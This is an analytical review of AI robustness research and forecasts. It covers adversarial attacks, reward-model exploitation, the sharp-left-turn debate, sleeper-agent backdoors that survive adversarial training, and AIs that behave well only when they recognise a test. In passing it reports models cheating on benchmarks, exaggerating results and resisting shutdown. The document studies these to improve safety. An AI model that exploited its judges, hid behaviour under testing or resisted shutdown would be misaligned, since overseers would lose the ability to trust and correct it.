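MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, drifted from their instructions and seldom abandoned a bad approach effectively. Some of these were failures of reliability and others of taste, and none involved an attacker.

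Resistance to attack thus has little to do with whether AI can automate research, because a laboratory can keep out planted instructions by cutting its agents off from the open internet, as Epoch AI did. A model's tendency to exploit whatever measures its success is more relevant. It wastes the checkers' time and could lead a project in the wrong direction, which slows automation but doesn't prevent it. Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that AI already automates a major part of the work by writing code and, increasingly, the tests for that code. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an interest in the claim, but METR's result is consistent with it. FutureSearch (2026) is cautious about the next step, giving about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research.

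### Unreliability and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that its effects will follow quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish the invention of methods, the development of products that use them, and organisations' slow adoption of those products. Unreliability delays adoption more than invention because, where mistakes have serious consequences, users wait for evidence that a system is dependable, and that evidence takes time to collect.

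A simple calculation shows why the delay varies so much between jobs. Suppose a correctly finished task saves an amount G and an uncaught error costs L. Unsupervised use pays only if the success rate p satisfies:

p > L / (G + L)

If a firm gains $50 each time a model succeeds, it comes out ahead only if the success rate is above 50% when an error costs $50, about 99% when it costs $5,000, and about 99.99% when it costs $500,000. The firm can therefore use a model to write first drafts years before it can use the same model to make payments.

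Attackers make the calculation harder because p then depends on their behavior as well as on the system. An agent may handle 99.9% of ordinary invoices correctly, but a thief who finds a kind of invoice it mishandles will send thousands of them. Average reliability is enough when inputs come from people with no reason to cheat, but the robustness gap limits where a system can be used if strangers can reach it and gain from its mistakes.

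Current evidence supports the argument fairly well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring criteria. Hong and colleagues think that benchmark results outpace economic effects partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. If so, benchmarks favour the work in which unreliability matters least.

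The argument applies much less to AI companies. Their staff are experts who can check results, most of their errors are reversible, and no regulator has to approve an experiment. OpenAI's researchers already delegate heavily to agents that finish fewer than half of the longer tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, responds that agents have made progress mainly where success is easy to verify, and that research involves much more than that. This is fair for now, but the objection rests on the limits of models' ability and judgement. If both improved, slow adoption would not keep the objection valid. AI research could be largely automated while hospitals were still running trials of AI systems.

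### AI that speeds up robustness research

If AI accelerates research, it should accelerate research on robustness too. Gleave and McLean argue that AI would make such research cheaper, and that once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems, fixing them could attract as much money as all of information security does today. Robustness might then arrive soon after very capable AI, even if it had lagged until then.

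Gleave and McLean note that attackers would get the same help, but hope that defence might eventually gain the advantage, as it did in cryptography. Codebreakers kept pace with codemakers until well into the twentieth century, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has withstood more than two decades of public scrutiny.

One reason to expect attackers to benefit first is that attacks are easier to check than defences. A program can confirm in moments that an altered photograph fools a classifier, so even an unreliable AI researcher can discover attacks by trying many. Confirming a defence requires showing that no allowed attack works, and people who published defences have often wrongly believed they had shown this. An AI researcher that exaggerates its results, as Sol and Fable 5 did, is therefore less useful for defence, where its claims are harder to check.

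Defenders can recover some of this advantage by training on new attacks. In the Go experiments, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a more efficient way to find attacks would remove most of the computation. Defences with mathematical guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, are also easier to check. Anthropic's automated researchers have already reduced ten known alignment failures, each of which had a test. The argument is therefore strong for failures that someone can measure, but weak for attacks that nobody has thought of, where a company must decide when it has searched for long enough.

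### Which timelines depend on robustness

| Event | Dependence on average reliability | Dependence on resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | weak where checking is cheap, moderate elsewhere | very weak |
| Automated AI research | moderate | weak |
| Wide unsupervised use | strong | strong wherever strangers can profit from errors |

Brittleness is therefore a poor reason to expect advanced AI to be invented late. A forecaster who expects current methods to stall needs evidence about learning itself, like Sutskever's, and the ARC-AGI-3 results have made a stall harder to argue for. The most useful evidence about automated research would come from repeating tests like Epoch AI's with many targets and many attempts at each, which would show whether a model's failures are random or systematic.

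Fragility is a good reason to expect delays before AI systems are used without supervision, but the delays will vary widely between uses. Waymo needed eight years to get from promising test drives to a driverless public service in one city. Work where errors matter little and users aren't trying to make the system fail needs no such wait. Transformative AI could come through wide use across the economy, or through automated research that produces new technology before most firms have changed how they work. If robustness stays poor, forecasters who expect the first route should predict a later date, but those who expect the second have much less reason to.

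## What robustness implies for how advanced AI turns out

Poor robustness may delay the use of AI without supervision, but a delay doesn't make the eventual outcome safe. Much depends on whether researchers learn to make AI systems robust before those systems can transform the world. Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, considered three cases and gave each a probability:

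| When researchers solve robustness | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers might still trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade, or divert most of its resources for a while, as long as they did no permanent damage and eventually ran out of tricks. The probabilities are personal judgements from March 2023, not based on a formal model.

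### Robustness before transformative AI

Researchers could find a much better defence at any time. Robustness might also improve gradually as AI becomes more capable, since many failures look like incompetence. KataGo, for instance, has trouble with positions that require careful counting. If today's systems only imitate intelligence, transformative AI is probably decades away, and truly intelligent systems may not have these weaknesses. Gleave and McLean find this argument plausible but are very uncertain, and they expect it to persuade mainly people who already think transformative AI is distant. They doubt that another decade of research would solve the problem, because the last decade made so little progress.

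Developments since 2023 make 20% look somewhat high. Given AI's recent results in mathematics, AI systems' failures under attack are no longer good evidence that transformative AI is far away, so defenders may have less time than they seemed to. Defences have improved, but experts who adapt their attacks can still break one of the best-defended models within hours.

If robustness came years before transformative AI, the outlook would be good. If it came only just in time, developers would have to use vulnerable AI systems to train, judge or inspect near-transformative ones. People could still check much of the work themselves at that stage and might notice an exploit, but they could miss a rare or subtle one, for example if a system disguised one small part of a very large network.

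### Robustness after transformative AI

Gleave and McLean think the most likely case is that AI systems become robust only after transformative AI brings the money and automated research that the problem has lacked. Until then, the most advanced systems would go through a vulnerable "childhood". Developers could protect them from outsiders by training them on computers with no outside connection, or by letting only a few approved people use them. Isolation is hard to combine with selling AI to the public, but the method is clear. Isolation can't stop a system from exploiting the helpers that inspect it or shape its training, because they have to interact with it.

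The history of cryptography gives some reason to think defenders will win eventually. In the Second World War, both sides read many of each other's secret messages. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, lasted until 1999, when codebreakers defeated it largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has held up since 2001.

Defenders pulled ahead by using longer keys. A key in the old encryption standard has 56 bits, so an attacker who tries every key faces 2⁵⁶ possibilities, about 7 × 10¹⁶. A key in the new standard has at least 128 bits, which gives at least 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's.

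Lengthening a cryptographic key adds far more work for attackers than for defenders, and machine learning has no known equivalent. In Howe and colleagues' experiments with language models, the compute attackers needed grew more slowly than the compute defenders spent on adversarial training. Cryptographers can also define success precisely, which is harder to do for a chatbot that has to answer free text from strangers and refuse only the harmful requests. The comparison with cryptography is a good reason not to treat a long record of failed defences as proof that defence is impossible, but it gives little indication of whether or when machine learning's defences will succeed.

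In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compares research on attacking machine learning to codebreaking in the 1990s, when people knew so little that new attacks were easy to publish. He warns that most real attackers will probably get in through ordinary insecure software. A model that no prompt can fool would still be dangerous if a thief could copy its weights and retrain it.

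### If AI systems can always exploit each other

Better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, so a simple forecast is that the balance between them will stay as it is. AI systems built in 2040 would then withstand the attacks of 2020 but not newer ones. Intelligence has not made humans immune to manipulation either. Cults have persuaded members to give up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among others who tried to deceive them.

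On the other hand, perfect robustness is possible in very simple settings. A program that searches every continuation of noughts and crosses can't lose. Gleave and McLean would not be surprised by a poker program whose losses to any opponent stay within a known limit. In open-ended work, systems might at least learn to detect an attack and adapt, though an attacker could then try to corrupt what they learn. Much more capable AI might eventually solve the problem, but a solution that came 50 years too late would do little for people living through the arrival of advanced AI.

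If AI systems are not robust, even one with good intentions could be tricked into harming the people it serves, and governments, criminals or misaligned AI systems would have strong reasons to try. Without technical protection, its owners might rely on deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Something similar already restrains governments in cyberspace, where they mostly spy on each other or make narrow attacks, such as the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

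Deterrence of this kind is unstable because victims often can't tell who attacked them. If an attack is worth G to the attacker, retaliation would cost the attacker C, and the victim has a chance q of identifying the right culprit, deterrence works only if:

G < q × C

When a missile launch reveals its origin, q is close to 1. If q is only 10%, deterring an attack requires retaliation that would harm the attacker more than ten times as much as the attack would benefit it.

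The number of possible attackers matters too. Few states have nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack needs much less equipment. Suppose each group able to launch a devastating attack has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one such attack is about 1% a year with ten groups and 63% with a thousand.

Gleave and McLean consider how conflict between AI systems might be prevented or do less harm. The systems could agree not to attack each other and alter themselves so that they provably can't, though verifying the change might be difficult. One system, or an alliance of developers, could become strong enough to hold off everyone else, which would concentrate power dangerously. They compare this to the Baruch Plan, a proposal to give the United Nations a permanent monopoly over nuclear technology. Conflict might also mostly transfer wealth instead of destroying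 it, in which case exploitable systems would be more a costly nuisance than a catastrophe.

### Many systems failing together

A catastrophe could also begin without an attacker. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers AI Impacts interviewed, described a "correlated automation failure", in which many AI systems fail at about the same time. In his scenario, a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack sharply changes conditions. A few automated systems go wrong, which makes conditions even more unusual. More systems then fail because conditions are far from anything in their training, and frightened people make mistakes too. If society depends heavily enough on these systems, it can't recover without them.

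The average reliability of AI systems does not show how likely they are to fail at the same time. Suppose 100 automated services each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁰. If all 100 run on the same model and fail under the same unusual conditions, the chance is 1%, although each service is as reliable as before.

Safeguards can also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that several layers of protection work only if the layers don't share weaknesses. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangers will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones.

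Small versions of such a failure have already happened, including the 2010 Flash Crash and the San Francisco power cut in which Waymo's cars overwhelmed their remote staff. People recovered from both, partly because they could do without the systems for a while. More capable models usually perform better under natural shifts, which should make such failures rarer. But if most firms rent their AI from the same few companies, each remaining failure will affect more firms.

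Christiano also thinks training may produce systems that seek influence, which would behave well for as long as that was the best way to gain more. Such systems might turn on people deliberately, rather than out of confusion, once a crisis had made recovery impossible. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions would do nothing to prevent this, and could make the systems more effective at it. He also worries that if developers are good at fixing small failures, society may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade it to take expensive precautions.

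### Whether capability or alignment generalises further

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), is more pessimistic. He expects some team will eventually train an AI whose skills carry over to fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, making it capable enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will not carry over with its skills. For example, an AI that had learned to let its operators shut it down would start to resist.

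Soares argues that very different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies them all. Nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers want, since accurate thinking serves almost any goal. Good reasoning may even undo earlier training, because a system with almost any goal can work out that it will achieve less if someone shuts it down. Soares compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and so produced hunger and sexual desire. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their aim.

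*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the related point that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour that fits human values. On this view, the main problem isn't that AI systems will misunderstand what people want.

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He gives five reasons:

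- Reward models are often small additions to a language model and need little training, which suggests that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can safely assume that it is bad. Uncertainty about how to act has no such simple remedy.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
- People's problems come mostly from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and seldom from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
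- Young children know what they want long before they can make it happen.

He adds that people write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a good deal about them from ordinary text.

These are good reasons to expect advanced AI to understand human values, but Soares doesn't deny that it will. He says a model's ability to answer moral questions is little evidence about what it will pursue. Millidge admits he doesn't fully understand how developers could instil values in a system that acts partly on learned habits. He also concedes that a reward model may have adversarial weaknesses if a more powerful system optimises directly against it, which is what Gao and colleagues observed.

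The evidence so far doesn't fit either claim neatly. The CoinRun agents kept their skill and lost the intended aim, as Soares would predict, but a little variety in training corrected them. Emergent misalignment shows that learned behaviour can generalise very far, but in the wrong direction. Training on good behaviour doesn't always generalise as far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early experiment in which a model trained on documents about aligned AI behaved better in tests close to those documents. The effect faded in more realistic chat and agent tests, where a model trained on documents about misaligned AI scored similarly.

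The general trend is more favourable to Millidge. AI has become far more capable since 2022, and some of the most capable models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, now cheat least. But Soares expected such good results before the turn and warned that they would create a false sense of security. He acknowledges that people who doubt him now may therefore go on doubting until it is too late. He could change his mind if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or perhaps if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he doesn't say in advance which levels.

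Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, objects that pessimists often treat bad behaviour as evidence while ignoring good behaviour. Both should count, and how much either should change a forecast depends on how likely each theory made it. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that Millidge and Soares are equally likely to be right, and that today's fairly good behaviour had a 95% chance if Millidge is right and an 80% chance if Soares is. The probability that Soares is right should then fall from 50% to about 46%. The fall is small because good behaviour was likely on his view too.

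A larger disagreement is about how suddenly capability will grow and how closely people will supervise it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, suggests that the two sides partly have different levels of supervision in mind, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. A reader's comment on the review replies that if progress is smooth, developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the training of the next, but the reader fears that AI improving itself without human involvement could break this pattern. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), Shah said he expected progress to be continuous, though very fast. He thought nobody had a compelling argument that AI made by machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe. That still seems a fair reading of the evidence.

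### From safe tests to dangerous situations

Even smooth progress would leave the difficulty that Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can observe an AI only in situations where misbehaviour would do limited harm. At some point they will put it in situations where it has a real chance of escaping human control, and rely on it not to try. They can't test this directly, because a failed test could itself be catastrophic.

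People do sometimes succeed at this kind of thing. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had it, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. But he lists five reasons why AI may be harder:

- People may be unable to tell whether an AI behaved well, even in a safe test.
- They may see that it behaved badly and still not know how to correct it, as with jailbreaks.
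- Some situations aren't available for testing, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer.
- The AI may deliberately behave well in tests to hide what it would do later.
- Researchers understand little of what happens inside it.

Deliberate deception worries Carlsmith most, because it makes other evidence about an AI's behaviour unreliable. If developers could rule it out, they could study ordinary distribution shifts and learn how well good behaviour carries over. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Its developers want to be sure it won't press a forbidden button that would give it more computing power when it does meet one. With deception ruled out, they could train it not to press the button, test it with fans of other teams that were also new to it, and, if it passed, be fairly confident about Dolphins fans.

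The step from safe tests to a real opportunity to take power may be different. Fans of different teams are much alike, but the first such opportunity may have no close equivalent among the tests. The theorem by Ben-David and colleagues guarantees nothing once a classifier can perfectly distinguish old conditions from new ones, and an AI that can always recognise a test can do this. Developers could try to fool it with a fake opportunity, but Carlsmith doesn't think they can count on this working against an AI more intelligent than they are. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when its prompt identified the task as a benchmark, which is an early sign of the difficulty.

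Carlsmith recommends that developers avoid making a system more capable at the same time as they first give it dangerous opportunities. It is easier to predict whether a kind and honest person would steal if given the chance than to predict how that person would behave after taking a drug that greatly increased their intelligence. He also argues that people don't have to get one enormous leap right, from today's AI to a vastly superhuman one. Each generation of AI has to be safe only in the situations it will meet, and could then help people make the next generation safe.

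The risks of several smaller leaps still accumulate. If each leap has a 95% chance of going well, independently of the others, ten in a row have about a 60% chance of all going well. An early success might raise the chances of later ones, since it is evidence that the method works. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* links a “first critical try” to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Mistakes before that point may be recoverable, so developers can learn from them.

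Carlsmith is also less worried than Soares about alignment being imperfect. He notes that image classifiers have adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person, yet are reliable enough for many uses, even on pictures unlike those in their training. An AI might similarly have strange motives and still refuse every opportunity for serious misbehaviour that it actually meets. This usefully corrects the idea that only perfect values are safe. The analogy is weaker if something is searching for the cases where the system fails. A classifier can be reliable because few people attack it, but an AI told to achieve a difficult long-term goal may itself search for a way around each prohibition. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, discusses that problem and still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems.

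### Whether a misaligned system would be brittle too

If AI systems stay easy to fool, misaligned ones may be easy to fool as well. Adversarial examples usually look like incompetence, and an incompetent system is less likely to threaten humanity. Gleave and McLean accept this point, but in their main scenario the danger comes from a different AI, a capable system that learns to exploit a brittle helper during training and becomes misaligned as a result. They also worry that a well-aligned but exploitable AI couldn't keep misaligned ones in check.

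Brittleness could still give early warning of misbehaviour. Investigators might, for example, jailbreak a suspect model and get it to reveal that it had broken into a company's server. They would need to check the claim, because a jailbroken model may invent a confession. The opportunity may be short, because an AI capable of hiding serious misbehaviour could soon be capable of making itself more robust, especially if it was already doing much of the company's research.

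Weaknesses might also limit what a misaligned system could achieve. Its developers would normally have a copy of its weights, so they could practise attacks on the copy as often as they liked, much as researchers did with KataGo. But a brittle system can do great damage if nobody finds the right flaw in time, and criminals or hostile governments could use the same flaw to take control of it. Brittleness helps most when the AI under suspicion is easier to fool than the tools that inspect it, and Gleave and McLean see no reason to expect that by default.

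### A conditional forecast

A forecaster can combine the three cases by multiplying the probability of each by the risk of an AI catastrophe in that case and adding the results:

Overall risk = P(before) × risk if before + P(after) × risk if after + P(never) × risk if never

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 5% if researchers solve robustness before transformative AI, 15% if they solve it afterwards and 30% if they never do. Gleave and McLean don't give these risk figures. With their probabilities for the three outcomes, the overall risk is 0.20 × 5% + 0.45 × 15% + 0.35 × 30% = 18.25%. A forecaster who is more optimistic about robustness, with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, gets 12.25%.

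That difference of six percentage points comes entirely from the assumption that the risks are far apart. The table repeats the calculation with two other sets of risks, and with probabilities slightly different from Gleave and McLean's:

| Probability of before, after, never | Risks of 5%, 15%, 30% | Risks of 12%, 15%, 18% | Risks of 20%, 15%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 45%, 35% | 18.25% | 15.45% | 14.25% |
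| 20%, 50%, 30% | 17.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 12.25% | 13.95% | 16.75% |

Someone who thinks vulnerable helpers are the main danger would choose widely separated risks, as in the first set. Someone who expects developers to correct a helper's mistakes as they appear would choose risks closer together, and optimism about robustness would lower the overall risk by only 1.5 points. The last set, which reverses the order, might suit someone who mainly fears competent systems with the wrong goals and thinks brittleness would expose or stop them. For that person, good news about robustness raises the overall risk. Soares's argument implies a high risk in all three cases, so moving probability between them would change his forecast little.

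Even if the risk from transformative AI were much lower when robustness is solved first than when it isn't, the difference wouldn't show how much robustness research improves safety. If transformative AI arrives late, researchers are more likely to have solved robustness first, but people also have more time to work on alignment, laws and international agreements. Part of the difference in risk would come from that extra time. To estimate the benefit of the research itself, a forecaster would have to compare worlds in which transformative AI arrives on the same date and only the robustness of the systems differs.

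## What the disagreement implies for alignment research

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that alignment research needs robustness even if no outsider ever attacks. Most methods for aligning an advanced AI rely on a second AI to train, judge or inspect the main one. If this helper has adversarial weaknesses, the main system may learn to exploit them. Researchers who disagree about how serious this danger is also tend to disagree about which projects deserve effort.

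### The helper-system argument

Gleave and McLean note that people can't check everything an advanced AI does, so developers leave some of the checking to a helper system. In 2023 they knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, so the helper will probably be vulnerable too. Training then pushes the main system towards whatever passes the helper's checks, including answers the helper accepts by mistake, and the developers end up with a system that passes without being aligned.

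The main system doesn't have to be clever or hostile for this to happen. Many algorithms that find adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they fool. In the Go experiments, an adversary that began with no knowledge of the game learned to beat KataGo decisively with 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and with 6% as much against a version with some protection.

The danger depends on whether the main system is able to exploit its helper and whether it gains anything by doing so. Gleave and McLean rated both for five kinds of method:

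| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight | medium | high | high |
| Imitation learning | medium | low | low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | high | low | medium |
| Auditing tools | low | medium | low to medium |

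Training a system to maximise a learned reward model's score also rewards it for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. People can correct the reward model during training, but the system may find new exploits faster than they can respond, or learn to fool them as well.

Scalable oversight gives human judges AI assistance with work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a person. The assistance makes the person harder to fool, but the systems are still trained on the person's verdict, and some answers may fool both the person and the assistant.

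A system that learns by imitation is trained to match examples of human behaviour and is not rewarded for pleasing a judge. The nearest thing to cheating is memorising the examples, which is fairly harmless. The drawback of imitation is that performance levels off at about the human level.

Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal for getting past that level. An imitator splits a hard question among copies of itself, and developers train a new model to reproduce the combined answer. The imitator may be very well equipped to exploit its copies' weaknesses, but it has no incentive to do so, since making a copy fail would spoil its own answer. The remaining danger is that one corrupted answer spreads through all the others.

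Auditing tools check a model for problems but aren't used to train it. The model may have little information about the tests and can't practise on them, though a model with long-term aims would have a reason to pass. If an expensive model fails one check, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than scrap it, which gives the model several chances to pass.

These ratings are personal judgements, and the last one now looks too favourable. It depends on a model knowing little about how its developers will test it, but Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt identified the task as a benchmark. The rating for reward models has held up better because Gao and colleagues measured the predicted decline in true quality.

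### Greenblatt's objection

In online discussions with Gleave, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued for regular retraining. He argued that if developers keep correcting the judge on the model's current answers, the judge's fragility only increases the number of human labels needed to reach the same result.

Greenblatt expected this cost to fall, because larger models learn more from each example and companies have strong commercial reasons to spend less on labels. He also thought the failures would be mostly harmless. A model that had learned to get high ratings from a faulty judge would just be less useful, and developers would notice the problem early because even weak models can learn to do this.

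Gleave agreed that the worst likely result of ordinary training on a reward model with regular human feedback was a model that moved from one exploit to the next, "useless, but probably not that dangerous". His main reply was that the number of labels needed might grow exponentially, while Greenblatt expected it to be manageable.

Suppose a reward model's mistakes depend on 30 yes-or-no features of an answer, such as whether it is long, confident or full of citations. About 30 corrections are enough if each one teaches the model how to treat one feature in general, but the model could need 2³⁰, or about a billion, if each correction covers only one combination of features. At that point, as Gleave noted, a developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the answers directly.

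Gleave thought the cost would matter most when developers want a model to far exceed human ability. So far, training on feedback has mainly needed to bring out skills that a model already learned from text. Teaching new skills would take many more steps, and fresh human labels for all of them might be too expensive. Greenblatt doubted that developers would need to teach new skills this way. Predicting human writing well may already require more ability than the writers had, so light training could be enough to bring out superhuman skills.

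They also disagreed about how rewarding a model for an exploit during training affects it. Gleave worried that the reward could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no reason why briefly training a model towards one exploit after another should affect its wider behaviour. Later evidence favours Gleave. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other settings, although methods such as inoculation prompting can reduce this effect.

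Greenblatt's argument is weakest where people can't tell whether an answer is good, because then nobody can supply the correction. He expected the same reasoning to cover debate and other forms of assisted judging, but Gleave did not. Gleave considered a partial solution in which a helper answers "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious. That should be easier than always being right, but researchers haven't solved adversarial example detection either.

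Gleave later said the exchange had moved him towards treating the problem as one of sample efficiency, though he still thought the cost could be very large.

### How to measure the cost

This part of the dispute is about how fast the number of labels needed grows, so an experiment could largely settle it. Researchers could choose tasks with known right answers and train a model against a learned judge until true quality started to fall. They would then label some of the model's current answers, retrain the judge and continue. They would measure how many labels the model needs to reach each level of true quality, and how that number changes with larger models and harder tasks. Greenblatt is right if the labels needed for each further gain stay roughly constant or fall as models grow, and Gleave is right if they keep multiplying.

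Gleave suggested a related test. Whenever people catch the model exploiting the judge, developers restore a copy of the model saved before the exploit, correct the judge, and repeat that stage of training. This removes whatever the model gained from the exploit. Comparing the speed of this process with that of ordinary training would give an estimate of the robustness tax.

Existing experiments support both sides. In support of Greenblatt, Howe and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness. But KataGo learned to beat every adversary it trained against and still lost to a new one, which supports Gleave. Neither experiment counted human labels or tested tasks that people struggle to judge.

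### Five research bets

A view about where robustness comes from makes some kinds of work look much better than others:

| Research | Most attractive to someone who expects robustness to come | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Improving robustness directly | only with targeted effort | attackers adapt to each defence |
| Tolerating weak parts | late or never | limits on a system may also limit its usefulness |
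| Inspecting internals | too late to trust judges of behaviour | the inspection tool may be fragile too |
| Formal guarantees | never, under present methods | nobody can state precisely what to prove |
| Waiting for capability | with general capability | the danger may arrive first |

Direct work on robustness looks most valuable to people with intermediate views. If greater capability alone has a 90% chance of making systems robust in time, such work can raise the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points. If the problem is insoluble, such work can't raise the chance at all. But someone who expects systems to become robust only after transformative AI arrives has good reason to work on the other methods in the meantime.

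Waiting for capability to improve robustness has some merit, because capability has brought robustness to many natural shifts and has made adversarial training more efficient. Yet *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins with the claim that AI safety will not be solved on its own. The record of jailbreaks supports this, since leading models of similar ability differed enormously in how well they resisted attack. Waiting is a reasonable policy for failures that cost money and that companies will notice, such as poor performance on unfamiliar documents, but a bad one for rare or hidden failures.

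### Training against rare catastrophes

In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tested whether adversarial training could make a particular failure almost impossible. They chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model had to continue short pieces of fiction without ever describing anyone being injured. A separate classifier rejected any proposed continuation that seemed to contain an injury.

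Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would miss. A software tool helped them by showing which words most affected the classifier's score and suggesting replacements. The team added the successful attacks to the training data, retrained the classifier and had the contractors attack again. Contractors now took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The retraining did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary text.

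Doubling an attacker's work is progress, but Redwood had aimed for a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and it later acknowledged that it had fallen well short. The classifier still missed some injuries in randomly chosen text, and adversarial training had not made those misses rarer. The UK AI Security Institute later measured a 40-fold increase between two commercial models in the time experts needed to break them. The task and the attackers were different, but the result suggests that a company that combines several defences can achieve much more than Redwood's first attempt did.

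A failure is harder to fix if attackers never find it, and adversarial training can then make a dangerous model look safer without making it safer. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then ran adversarial training with prompts that provoked the misbehaviour without containing the trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

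Researchers have tried to avoid searching for the trigger by using latent adversarial training, in which they alter a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well anyway. They need to imagine the kind of misbehaviour but not the input that causes it. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that this method removed planted triggers better than earlier ones, even when the researchers didn't know what the triggers were.

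The Alignment Research Center, a theory group, instead wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe. Random testing will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion answers, but a service that gives three billion answers a day will average three such failures daily. One method samples from a different mix of inputs, q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference:

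P(failure) = average over q of [ p(x)/q(x) × F(x) ]

Here p(x) is how often input x occurs in ordinary use, q(x) is how often it occurs in the special mix, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton found that this method beat plain random sampling on small language models. Using it to prevent a catastrophe would be much harder, because somebody would have to find a mix of realistic inputs in which misbehaviour is fairly common, and a model trying to hide would misbehave only in situations that are hard to guess.

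Companies have more immediate success with attacks they can already recognise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could match all the participants in its bug bounty at breaking its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The bounty pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological filters from April to September.

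The usual argument against more direct work is that the field is crowded. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini speaks of "hundreds and thousands" of papers on defending image classifiers, most with little lasting result. Gleave and McLean therefore recommended studying unrestricted attacks and language models over more defences against pixel changes. They also warned that the easiest way to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable, so they wanted safety researchers to aim to close the robustness gap and not merely raise worst-case scores.

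### Methods that tolerate weak parts

Gleave and McLean preferred fault-tolerant alignment, which assumes that some components will fail and limits the damage. They compared it to giving a computer program only the permissions it needs, so that a flaw in the program can't expose the rest of the system.

One way to do this is to limit how hard a system optimises against its judge. Suppose an imitator rarely produces a catastrophic answer, with probability ε. If it writes n answers and a judge picks one, then however badly the judge errs:

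Chance of a catastrophic choice ≤ n × ε

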